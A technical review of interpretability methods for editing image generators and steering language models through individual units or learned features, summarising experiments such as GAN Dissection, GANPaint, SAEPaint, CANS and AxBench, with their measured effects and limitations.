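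In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues traced the effect of such an edit through later layers by measuring how much each unit changed relative to its usual activation. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, it was larger for edits near a building than for edits near trees or sky. The difference therefore arises in the later layers, but the researchers say they don't know how those layers suppress the signal.

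This dependence on context makes the tool easy to use, but it also limits the user's control. A person who can't draw a door in perspective can still add one, because the user chooses only the object and its rough position. Someone who tries to add a door to a tree will probably not get one, because the generator was trained on photographs of churches, where doors don't appear in trees. On the project page for *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the program does not always do what the user wants.

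A failed edit is also hard to diagnose because different causes leave the user with the same unchanged picture. If no door appears, the units may be the wrong ones, their activations may be too low, or the surroundings may prevent the model from drawing a door.

The door experiment also complicates the claim that a unit causes an object. If forcing the door units on always worked at half of all positions and never at the other half, the average effect would be the same as if it worked half the time at every position, but the tool would be much more predictable. Users can't tell from the average alone which kind of tool to expect, so a study needs to break the result down by surroundings, as Bau and colleagues did.

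### Removing units that cause artefacts

Some generated pictures contain obvious visual flaws, or artefacts. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked for units that cause them. They examined the ten images that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in one layer and picked out 20 units whose images had noticeable flaws. This typically took a person ten minutes. They then ablated those units in 10,000 pictures in which the units were highly active.

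They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones. It runs both sets through a standard classifier and measures how much the average and spread of the classifier's activations differ between them, so a lower FID is better. They also collected 20,000 judgements from online workers, who compared the altered pictures with the originals.

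| Pictures | FID | Workers who found the altered picture more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artefact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random ablation rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units would help. The result shows that ablation repairs bad pictures, but the researchers selected those pictures because the faulty units were active in them, so the gain over all of a generator's output is likely to be smaller.

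An automatic search was less precise. For each unit, the researchers took the 10,000 of 200,000 images that activated it most strongly and used FID to compare them with real images. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 that people had picked.

This is stronger evidence of practical usefulness than the painting examples, because the edit had a clear goal, people judged the result, and there was a control. The edit also didn't depend on matching units to named concepts, since the researchers only had to recognise that a unit's images looked wrong.

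### Editing real photographs

The painting program edits pictures that the generator made, because their activations are available. A photograph has no such activations, so a program has to find activations that reproduce it. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020) did this in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, which presents an editor called GANPaint.

First, an auxiliary network estimates the activations of the fourth layer from the photograph. The computer then adjusts them step by step to bring the generator's output closer to the photograph. On pictures the generator had made, this method recovered activations with a correlation of about 99.9% to the true ones. On real photographs, it reproduced the general colours and shapes but lost details. The church generator left out people and vehicles entirely, which suggests that it could not represent them well.

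GANPaint corrects this by adapting the generator to each photograph. It leaves the early layers unchanged because they determine which objects appear and where, and changing them would make the unit labels unreliable. A second small network learns to multiply the activations in the later layers by factors close to one, until the output matches the photograph everywhere outside the painted area. This takes 1,000 steps after each edit, or just under 30 seconds on one graphics processor. In the meantime, the user sees a rougher preview.

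The edit itself mixes old and new activations:

new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × s × p

Here α is 1 for the concept's units at the painted positions and 0 everywhere else, p is the unit's average activation for the concept, and s is the strength the user selects. Setting s to zero erases the object. Taking p from a second photograph copies the look of the object in that photograph, although for domes this changed the shape but not the colour.

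The researchers asked 206 online workers which of two versions of an edited photograph was more realistic. They used 20 edited photographs and collected 1,200 comparisons for each rival method. Workers preferred the adapted generator to the unadapted one in 62.6% of comparisons, and to pasting the generated object into the photograph with simple colour matching in 83.2%. They preferred it to Laplacian pyramid blending, an older way to hide the seam, in 52.8%, which is weak evidence of an advantage given only 20 photographs. The workers judged finished pictures and did not use the editor, so the study measured how well GANPaint blends an edit into a photograph, not whether people could make the edits they wanted.

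Erasing objects remained unreliable. When a user removed the chairs from a room, distorted pieces that looked like chair legs stayed behind. Bau and colleagues attribute such failures to representations that don't fully separate one object from another.

### Units in diffusion models

Most leading image generators are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of these models, typically take 50 steps, and a faster version called SDXL-Turbo takes one to four. Editing through units is harder in diffusion models than in GANs because someone has to decide at which steps to change the activations. The prompt may also conflict with the edit.

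Research on single units in these models has mostly aimed to stop a model from producing an unwanted concept at all, such as a harmful one. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) describes ConceptPrune, a method that removes units whose activations correlate strongly with the unwanted concept. It suppresses the concept well but can make other images worse, because removing whole units is too coarse.

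Overlap between concepts is a likely reason. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identified the units that respond to each of 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and computed the IoU of each pair of sets. The IoU reached 0.71 even for some concepts from different categories. If two concepts have 100 units each, an IoU of 0.71 means they share about 83, so zeroing one concept's units would switch off most of the other's.

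Retraining the units instead of removing them creates a different problem. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) found that the set of units most relevant to a concept changed after every training step, so their method identifies the units again as training proceeds.

### Painting with learned features

Newer painting tools use directions in activation space instead of single units. These directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express the activations at each position as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers treat each learned direction as a feature.

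In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on four blocks of layers in SDXL-Turbo. Each autoencoder they used for editing had 5,120 features. Their tool, SAEPaint, lets a user choose a feature and mark an area on a 16-by-16 grid, then adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations there. Subtracting the direction weakens the feature. David Bau, who led the work on GANs, is a coauthor.

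They also compared features with single units. Each test used two prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", and the benchmark had 296 such pairs in nine categories of edit. They copied the most relevant features or units from one picture's calculation into the other's, within the area of the object. One automatic score measured how well the result matched the text of the intended edit, and another measured how much it differed from the original picture.

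For the same amount of change to the picture, features came closer to the intended edit than units did in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object. In one example, the object moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing.

Some of the features' advantage over units may come from where the researchers made the edit, because the 51,200 units per block came from inside its layers, while the features described the block's combined output. Copying all the activations in the marked area, without dividing them into features, was also highly effective, although features still did better in the same eight categories.

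The choice of layers matters here, as it does in GANs. EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, a project page for this work, shows images generated from an empty prompt with only one feature switched on. Features from an early block produced recognisable pictures, and those from a late block produced textures.

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes Paint With Ember, a program the interpretability company released in 2025. The program edits the early block of SDXL-Turbo, which determines the main elements of a picture. Goodfire's autoencoder found 10,240 features, and hundreds can be active in one picture. That is too many to handle one by one, so the program groups features that occur together in the same parts of a picture, usually into three to eight groups. A user can paint with a group, erase it, drag it elsewhere, or change the weights of the features inside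 it. In one example, changing the weights turned a sailboat into a ship with large sails.

Even some ordinary concepts needed a group of features. No single feature represented a whole cat's head, and painting with only the strongest feature in the "cat head" group produced an odd creature instead of a cat. Learned features, like single units, therefore don't guarantee one control for each thing a user wants to add.

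These edits also adapt to their surroundings. Goodfire reports a feature for putting hands on one's face in distress. When it was applied to a monkey, the monkey touched its face with paws rather than human hands.

The timing of an edit determines what it can change. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that changing features in a chosen area during the early steps of generation could control the picture's layout. Changing features across the whole picture in the final steps altered only minor details of texture. The early edits had to be strong to work consistently, possibly because other connections carry the original information around the edited layer. But *CASL* (2026) notes that stronger edits to activations often change a person's identity, the background or the lighting along with the intended attribute.

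Users can also paint without knowing what units or features represent. *DiffBrush* (Chu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's hand-drawn strokes to guide a diffusion model. The program adjusts the model's internal representation during the denoising steps so that the picture follows the strokes, and it needs no labelled units or extra training. This weakens the original argument for the painting program, because people can edit images through a model's internal activations without anyone labelling them first. Labels are more useful when a person wants to know which controls exist, or to adjust one part of a concept, as in the boat example.

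### What researchers measured about users

Like the GAN painting program, SAEPaint comes with example edits and an interactive tool but no test of how well people can use it. Goodfire limited the text prompt in Paint With Ember to describing a style because user testing suggested that people enjoyed the tool more that way. Open-ended prompts could conflict with what the user had painted. Goodfire reports neither the number of testers nor any measurements, so its user testing is little evidence of how well the tool works.

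Studies of other image editors show what such measurements could look like. *Overpainting* (2026) edits pictures with a diffusion model and a painted mask. In its user study, 11 people each tried to reproduce a target picture, once with an ordinary two-part mask and once with a three-part mask, and most preferred the three-part one. Giving everyone the same target lets researchers check whether users achieved what they set out to do. A test of unit painting could similarly ask people to add a particular door to a particular wall.

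It would also have to measure how much control people feel they have. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) tested Atelier, a program that turns a request into a set of adjustable controls, with 12 people who edit images. They strongly preferred controls that the AI had put together and made more manual adjustments with them. Yet they felt significantly less in control, apparently because the AI had decided which controls they could use. A palette of units raises the same concern, since the generator's training and the list of concepts determine what is on it.

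## Steering language models through individual units

GANPaint changes units at one location in an image. A language model's reply has no equivalent location, so most steering methods change a unit's activation at every token, and the same change has to work throughout the reply.

The earliest experiments used recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit's activation made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues altered units in a translation model, which changed the tense of some of its translations.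 Current language models are transformers, which have far more units in a different arrangement.

### Where the units are

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and each layer adds to it. The attention step adds information from other tokens. The feed-forward step then works on each token separately. Most research on units in language models concerns this feed-forward step. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, has 32 layers with 9,216 feed-forward units each, or 294,912 in total.

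Each unit calculates one number from the residual stream, its activation a. The layer multiplies a by a fixed list of weights v, the unit's output vector, and adds up the results for all n units:

new stream = old stream + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Changing a unit's activation changes how much of the vector v the layer adds, but not v itself. Steering through one unit is therefore a special case of steering along a direction, limited to the directions that training produced for individual units.

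Two of the studies below use other elements. The units in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) are the individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention step. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses units in a replacement model, where specially trained components stand in for parts of the original network. Those components are easier to interpret than the original units, so success with them is weaker evidence that the original units would work as well.

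### Three ways to change an activation

Researchers fix a unit's activation at a constant, multiply it, or add an offset to it. The table shows what each change does to a unit whose activation is 0 at one token and 2 at another.

| Change | Formula | Where a was 0 | Where a was 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix at 3 | a → c | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | a → α × a | 0 | 3 |
| Add 1 | a → a + δ | 1 | 3 |

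Setting a unit's activation to a constant, which is called ablation when the constant is zero, removes every difference in that activation between tokens. Multiplying the activation strengthens or weakens the unit only where it is already active, so it can't introduce a behaviour at a token where the unit is inactive. Adding an offset changes the activation at every token but keeps the differences between tokens.

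*Language Arithmetics* compared these options on units that respond to particular languages. Adding to the activations or multiplying them worked better than replacing them on tasks that included translation, question answering and making a model reply in a chosen language. Adding and multiplying were also more effective for languages with plenty of training text.

### The procedure

The studies differ in their details, but a complete experiment has five steps:

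1. Collect texts that show the target behaviour and similar texts that don't.
2. Run both sets through the model and rank its units by how much their activations differ, by their estimated effect on the output, or by a search that tries out changes.
3. Choose one of the three formulas and a strength.
4. Generate new text and compare it with text from the unsteered model and from equally strong changes to random units.
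5. Test the steered model on unrelated tasks.

### Finding units by contrast

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, wanted a chatbot character that keeps some distance from the person it is texting. They wrote a guarded reply and an eager reply to each of eight messages. In answer to a question about meeting again soon, for example, the guarded character is busy and might have time next week, while the eager one suggests tomorrow. They ran the 16 replies through Qwen3.5-4B, averaged each unit's activations over each reply, and ranked the units by the size of this score:

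score = (‖v‖ / m) × average of (guarded activation − eager activation)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the unit's output vector and m is the typical length of the residual stream in that layer. Without this factor, units whose activations vary a lot would rank highly even if their output vectors were too short to matter. The search led to unit 7515 in layer 9.

The results depended heavily on the choice of comparison text. In earlier attempts, Chawla and Dhiman compared guarded replies with those of an ordinary AI assistant. The units they found either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. A contrast search picks up any difference between its texts, and these two sets of replies differed in much more than how guarded they were.

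*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) used much more data. The researchers built two collections, one of 25,800 sentences and one of 4,176, each divided equally between feminine, masculine and gender-neutral wording. For each unit and category, they combined three measures: the difference in average activation relative to its spread, the difference in how often the unit was active, and the proportional difference in average activation. They assigned a unit to a category only if it scored highest for that category and passed a threshold.

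To test the units, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms with the units for the other two switched off, then counted the gendered and neutral words. They report that this controlled the output more precisely than two earlier methods, producing fewer words from the wrong categories. The prompt already asked for the target form, so the experiment shows that switching off units can reinforce an instruction, but not that it can replace one.

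On the larger collection, most of these units were in the first three layers of both models. You et al. suggest that early layers detect cues such as pronouns and gendered job titles. These cues are easy to find because each sentence contains exactly one gendered or neutral term and at least one matching pronoun. A unit that only distinguishes "she" from "they" would score well, so the results are better evidence of control over wording than of control over a model's assumptions about men and women.

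### Estimating effects and searching for combinations

A contrast shows which units differ between two sets of texts, but not which of them affect the output. One could change every unit in turn and measure the result, but that would take a separate run of the model for each unit. Attribution methods use a gradient instead, which is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. The estimate for adding δ to a unit is:

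effect ≈ gradient × δ

One calculation gives the gradients of all units. But using them to estimate the effect of changing a unit assumes that doubling the change doubles the effect, and that changing one unit doesn't alter the effect of changing another.

Ernst and colleagues found that both assumptions fail. They took the 16 units with the highest estimated benefit for translating English words into French in Llama 3.2 (3B) and changed a sample of them, singly and in pairs. Changing some of the units lowered the model's score for the correct word. When they changed two units together, the best strength for one depended on how strongly they changed the other.

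Their own method, Distributed Sparse Interventions, therefore uses the estimate only as a starting point. The researchers measure how each unit's average activation differs between prompts with ten worked examples of a task and prompts with none. They multiply this difference by the gradient and keep the units with the largest products. A search then repeatedly adjusts each unit's strength and can swap units in and out, up to a fixed number of units. Each unit's final offset is the measured difference multiplied by the strength the search found.

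They tested the method on 12 tasks. The answer appears in the prompt in six of them, such as picking the fruit from a list of words, but not in the other six, such as naming a country's capital. The table gives the average accuracy on prompts without examples.

| Where the answer is | Units changed | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | None | 28% | 3% | 12% |
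| In the prompt | 64, chosen by estimate only | 73% | 65% | 74% |
| In the prompt | 64, after the search | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Not in the prompt | None | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Not in the prompt | 64, chosen by estimate only | 66% | 53% | 72% |
| Not in the prompt | 64, after the search | 89% | 87% | 86% |

The 64 units make up less than 0.1% of the attention-head units in each model. Changing thousands of units instead added only one to three percentage points. With 64 or more units, the method also worked within a single layer, but smaller sets did much better when spread over several layers.

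These effects are large, although the researchers scored only the first token of each answer. The intervention makes the models carry out a task that the prompt doesn't demonstrate. It doesn't teach them anything, because they can often do these tasks equally well after seeing ten examples.

Ernst and colleagues then used the method to make two versions of Gemma 2 bring particular concepts into open-ended replies. They compared the sets of 256 units for 150 concepts that worked well in the larger version. Concepts with similar meanings tended to share units, but 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets. An average set therefore contains at least 65 of these shared units, about a quarter of the set. So a unit in the set that steers a model towards science may not be specific to science.

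*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports an even worse result for gradients. A search that compared activations on contrasting prompts recovered all four units known to control a behaviour, while a gradient ranking with the same amount of computation recovered none. According to Liu, these units push the residual stream in a direction that has almost no immediate effect on the output but that later layers amplify. Four units are too few to settle which search is better in general, but together with the gap between estimate and search in the table, they are a good reason to treat gradient rankings as lists of candidates.

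### Small sets that are sufficient for an output

In *WASD*, Yu and colleagues look for units that, when held at fixed activations, are enough to keep the model's next token the same when the prompt changes. For each prompt, their program makes variants by deleting or replacing words. It fixes each unit's activation at 6.5 times the highest value that the unit reaches on any variant. It then goes through the units in order of their estimated contribution and keeps each one that makes the original output more stable. Once the output stays the same on at least 90% of the variants, the program removes any unnecessary units from the set.

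On SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, the sets contained 1.53 units on average and preserved Gemma-2-2B's output 91.9% of the time. Holding the three units with the largest estimated contributions preserved it only 46.4% of the time, and holding the top ten only 31.0%. On CounterFact, a collection of factual statements to complete, the sets preserved the output 92.6% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the top three units and 50.3% for the top ten.

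The scores above 90% mostly reflect the search's stopping rule. The sets' small size is more surprising, but the strength of the intervention may explain it, since holding a unit at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation might force one particular word. Yu and colleagues recognise this danger and chose the factor of 6.5 by testing which value gave the best results. But that test can't detect the problem, because a unit that produced the same word after every prompt would get a perfect score. Such a unit would be useful for controlling the output but misleading as an explanation of why the model originally chose that word.

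They also extended the method to whole replies. In one case study, another language model judged whether Gemma's output was in Chinese, and the program searched for units that kept the output in Chinese when the prompt was in English.

### Setting the strength

An offset of 5 may be huge for one unit and negligible for another, because their output vectors have different lengths. Chawla and Dhiman therefore express strength as a fraction d of the residual stream's typical length m:

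δ = d × m / ‖v‖

If the stream has a length of 20 and the unit's output vector has a length of 0.5, a strength of 0.3 means adding 0.3 × 20 / 0.5 = 12 to the activation. This adds a vector of length 6 to the stream, which is 30% of the stream's length.

Increasing the strength for unit 7515 up to 0.4 generally made replies more distant. At 0.5, replies became vaguer instead of colder, and raters found them less coherent.

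Liu offers a general account of why such limits exist. Later layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so its direction matters and its length largely doesn't. Adding t times a unit's output vector v turns the stream r towards v. For most units the two are almost at right angles to begin with, which gives:

g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Here g is the length of the added vector relative to the stream, and θ is the angle between the altered stream and v. The value of cos θ is 0 when nothing is added and 0.71 when the added vector is as long as the stream. As cos θ approaches 1, the unit's output overwhelms the rest of the stream, and the text becomes repetitive or turns into gibberish.

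In this account, a behaviour switches at one value of cos θ, called the trigger, and the text collapses at another, called the ceiling. A unit gives coherent control only if the trigger is below the ceiling. Liu calls the range between them the control window.

In two harmless examples, a unit in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switches the model's output from English to Chinese, and a unit in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply instead of add. A simple program can check either result, so nobody has to judge whether the behaviour has changed. For switches like these, the trigger is about 0.3, meaning the added vector is about 31% as long as the residual stream vector.

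In the Qwen and Llama models, the text collapses when the added vector is 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the stream. This puts the ceiling at 0.81 to 0.86, which leaves a wide window between the point where the behaviour switches and the point where the text collapses. In Gemma models, the text collapses at 0.31 times the stream's length, which puts the ceiling at about 0.30, roughly where the behaviour would switch.

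As Liu acknowledges, the rule is close to a definition, since coherent control means that the behaviour has switched and the text hasn't collapsed. The account can be tested only if it predicts the two thresholds before anyone changes the unit. Liu calculates the ceiling from the model's weights and one run on ordinary text, with a correction for each model family. Liu has no such calculation for the trigger, and estimates it from the type of behaviour and the length of text over which the behaviour has to appear.

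Liu tested these predictions on 15 units that had not been used to develop the account. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average. Predictions about whether a unit would give coherent control were right for 11 of the 15, while always giving the more common answer would have been right for 10.

An advantage of one unit in 15 shows very little. A method with a two-in-three chance of being right about each unit would get 11 or more right about 40% of the time. The account's survival doesn't add much either, because Liu records a unit that never responds at any strength where the output stays coherent as a separate kind of closed window, not as a failed prediction. There is good evidence that strength has a usable range, but not that one can tell in advance which units have one.

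Text quality can also drop at steering strengths well below the point of collapse. A steered reply can pass a test for gibberish and still be worse than the unsteered one. In Liu's figures for Qwen models, collapse begins at 1.4 or higher, but Chawla and Dhiman saw coherence drop at 0.5 on a nearly identical scale.

### Keeping the model's other abilities

A unit that affects the target behaviour may also matter for unrelated tasks. *DPN-LE* found that methods for changing a model's personality through its units worked but lowered the model's overall performance, and that the units involved also carried general knowledge.

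Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, include this cost in the calculation of each unit's strength. The name stands for Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering. The method multiplies the activation of every feed-forward unit by a coefficient of its own, and two quantities determine the coefficient for unit j:

- The benefit gⱼ is the gradient of the target behaviour with respect to the coefficient. Wu and colleagues measure the behaviour by the probability of certain words in the model's own replies. To reduce toxicity, for example, a language model marks the toxic words, and the method makes them less likely.
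- The cost Fⱼ measures how sensitive the model's output on general text is to the same coefficient.

Let Δⱼ be the change in the coefficient from its normal value of 1. The method looks for the changes with the largest total benefit whose total cost stays within a budget ε:

maximise Σ gⱼΔⱼ, subject to ½ Σ (Fⱼ + λ)Δⱼ² ≤ ε

The small constant λ prevents any unit from having a cost of zero. At the best solution, a little more budget must bring the same benefit whichever unit receives it, or one could gain by moving budget between units. The benefit grows at rate gⱼ and the cost at rate (Fⱼ + λ)Δⱼ, so the ratio of the two must be equal for all units. This gives a formula that needs no search:

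Δⱼ = k × gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ), where k = √(2ε / Σ gᵢ²/(Fᵢ + λ))

Suppose two units both have a benefit of 2, but their costs, including λ, are 1 and 4. With a budget of 0.1, k is √(0.2/5) = 0.2. The first coefficient becomes 1.4 and the second 1.1, so the second unit, which matters more to general text, changes a quarter as much as the first. The method then limits extreme coefficients and multiplies each unit's output vector by its coefficient. This has the same effect as multiplying the unit's activation, and the steered model runs as fast as the original.

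The share of test prompts that led Qwen3-4B to produce toxic text fell from 19.17% to 1.00%, and its average ability score, based on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, did not drop. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 17.75% to 0.75%, while the average ability score dropped by 0.06 points.

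These results are impressive, but the steering examples came from the same collections of prompts as the tests, so the tests don't show how well the method would work on different material. A model can also avoid false answers by answering less often. Nguyen tested a different method, which steers along directions, and found that it made a model much more likely to abstain when the model had to write its own answers.

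The formula also ignores interactions between units, treating the effect of changing two units as the sum of their separate effects. It relies on gradients, which Ernst and colleagues found unreliable for large changes. This unreliability may matter less here, because Wu and colleagues make limited changes to many units, whereas Ernst and colleagues make larger changes to a few.

An average over standard tests can miss a problem that appears only in the situation where people will use the steering. On six ordinary assistant tasks without a character prompt, Chawla and Dhiman's unit hardly affected how well Qwen3.5-4B did what it was asked, with the rating falling from 4.06 to 3.97 out of 5 at a strength of 0.3. With the character prompt, the same strength made the model avoid a simple multiplication. The steered character gave the product of 9 and 6 in only one of three replies, compared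 with all three for the unsteered character. One of the evasive replies was "Who cares about math". Whenever the steered character gave a number, it was correct, so the model could still multiply, but the character's coldness had spread to questions it should have answered.

### Comparing with random units

Any strong enough change to a language model affects its replies, so a striking reply doesn't show that the chosen unit is special. To build the Neuron Persona Library, an online collection, its makers pushed each of a model's 442,368 feed-forward units up and then down, and asked the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. At that rate, 50 arbitrary pushes should produce about two such replies.

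In their final test, Chawla and Dhiman compared unit 7515 with three random units from the same layer. They generated 27 replies for each condition, and three language models, which were not told how each reply had been produced, rated its distance from 1 to 5. The average ratings for unsteered replies were between 1.08 and 1.17, depending on the rater. Pushing unit 7515 at a strength of 0.3 raised them to between 2.58 and 2.96. The random units, pushed equally hard, gave averages from 1.17 to 2.00.

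Unit 7515 clearly outperformed the three random units, but part of its effect isn't specific to it. For one rater, the strongest random unit produced almost half the shift that unit 7515 did. Three units is also a very small sample from a layer of 9,216. If 10% of those units worked as well as unit 7515, three random picks would miss all of them 73% of the time.

The researchers also alternated the direction of the push between messages to make the character alternate between warm and distant. Over 24 planned mood changes, the ratings moved in the intended direction 18 to 21 times, compared with 7 to 9 times for a random unit. But replies on the "warm" turns had nearly the same distance ratings as unsteered replies, which were already close to the bottom of the scale, so in these conversations the unit mostly made the character distant or returned it to its usual tone.

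Evidence from people is limited because the researchers recorded only one reviewer's answers. That reviewer tended to find the steered replies more distant than those from random units, but judged many pairs about the same.

### Recipes that don't carry over

Enthusiasts share single-unit recipes online, each listing a model, a unit, a strength and a name for the effect. Chawla and Dhiman tried four recipes from a catalogue called Neuronary before searching for a unit of their own. "Partner" made the character use the word "partner" without changing how it treated the other person. "Sleepy" added talk of sleep, "Second Guesser" made the model repeat the prompt or drop the character, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive, incoherent text.

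This is a weaker result than a failed replication, because the researchers wanted a guarded but warm character, and none of those names describes one. A unit called "Sleepy" that makes the model bring up sleep arguably matches its name. The result does show that a unit's name is a poor guide to its effect. Inserting a topic is different from changing how a character behaves, but both can look like success in a short example.

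Chawla and Dhiman also cite three replication reports from 2026: *Persona neurons, pushed hard* and *What steering demos measure* by N. Watson, and *I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo* by M. Bowling. According to their summary, many published recipes were fragile or nonspecific. The effects varied with strength, evaluation method, and quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Strength is an especially easy source of disagreement. Chawla and Dhiman took their scale from a public tool but measured the stream's typical length on a different passage of text, so the same strength setting changes the stream by a different amount in each program.

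Some findings do hold up when replicated with controls. Nguyen repeated an earlier study of units linked to hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. In Gemma-3-4B, a classifier that used just 38 units detected hallucinated answers to trivia questions with 76.5% accuracy on new examples. Amplifying those units increased the model's tendency to comply when it shouldn't by 6.3 percentage points on one benchmark, while amplifying random units had no such effect. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, reports small sets of influential units in Gemma-2-2B. Their effects passed checks in which the author reversed the sign of the change, moved it to other positions in the text, or applied it to random units. The author is reasonably confident that such sets exist, but less confident that they carry over to other tasks and models or that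 people can interpret them.

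## Checking whether unit control beats other methods and helps people

If a chosen unit outperforms random units, it has a special effect on the model. That alone is no reason to use it, because a person who wants a chatbot to answer in Chinese can simply ask. The main experiments of Yu and colleagues compare their sets of units only with units ranked highly by another interpretability tool, Circuit Tracer. This comparison can show which tool finds better units, but not whether controlling a model through its units works better than writing a prompt.

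### What a fair comparison needs

A claim of better control should pass a test with these parts:

- Every method tries to produce the same behaviour in the same model.
- One rival is a prompt that asks for the behaviour.
- Another is a fine-tuned model, meaning one that researchers have trained further on examples of the behaviour. A cheap form called LoRA trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone.
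- Researchers measure side effects, such as lost accuracy on unrelated questions.
- Random units, changed equally strongly, serve as a control.

Researchers should also choose a suitable strength for each method, using different prompts from those used for the final score. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) sets out a protocol that tests a range of strengths, checks that the text is coherent at each one, and repeats the test with a matched random direction. The protocol is designed to catch cases where stronger steering replaces one behaviour with another, which a test at a single strength would miss. It counts this as having happened when signs of the original behaviour fall at least 30 percentage points below their peak while fewer than 10% of the outputs break down.

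### Directions and sparse autoencoders

The simplest rival to a unit is a direction computed from two averages. Researchers run texts with and without the behaviour through the model, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract:

direction = average with the behaviour − average without it

Suppose a layer's three units have average activations of 2, 5 and 1 on texts that show the behaviour and 1, 5 and 3 on texts that don't. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the direction (1, 0, −2). Steering at a strength of 2 adds 2 to the first unit's activation, leaves the second unchanged and subtracts 4 from the third. Chawla and Dhiman started with the same kind of subtraction when they searched for a guarded chatbot character, but they kept only one unit.

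A sparse autoencoder provides a large stock of directions before anyone has chosen a behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which roughly ten are active at any one token. The autoencoder turns the model's activations x into a list of feature activations z, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

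Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights, and σ sets every feature activation below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for each active feature.

To steer, one sets the activation of feature f to a chosen value α and rebuilds the activations. The rebuilt version is never perfect, so the program also adds back the original error, x − x̂. All the other features then cancel out, which leaves:

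new x = x + (α − z_f) × d_f

The vector d_f is the feature's row of W₂, so turning up one feature adds a direction, just as with the two averages. Ernst and colleagues point out that this changes one number in the autoencoder but usually changes a great many units in the model.

### AxBench and the replies to it

AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, compares these methods on open-ended writing. A steered model receives ordinary instructions and has to work a given concept into its replies. Another language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

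score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept more often.

The benchmark paper reports that prompting clearly performed best and was much more effective than LoRA. It also concludes that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Only one of the methods that change activations was competitive with fine-tuning, and it trains a direction on labelled examples.

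Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels were part of the problem. If a feature labelled "baseball" represents something else, steering with it will fail even if the method is good. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which the feature was active, then checked how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded tags with few posts and features with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all of them.

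On tags from several forums, the features in Gemma-2-9B scored about as well as AxBench's published result for LoRA, but below prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed when the researchers looked only at whether the replies contained the concept, so the new labels seem to describe what the features cause.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the two methods were tested on different behaviours. LoRA's published score is for AxBench's own concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen's features were tested on Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the older labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

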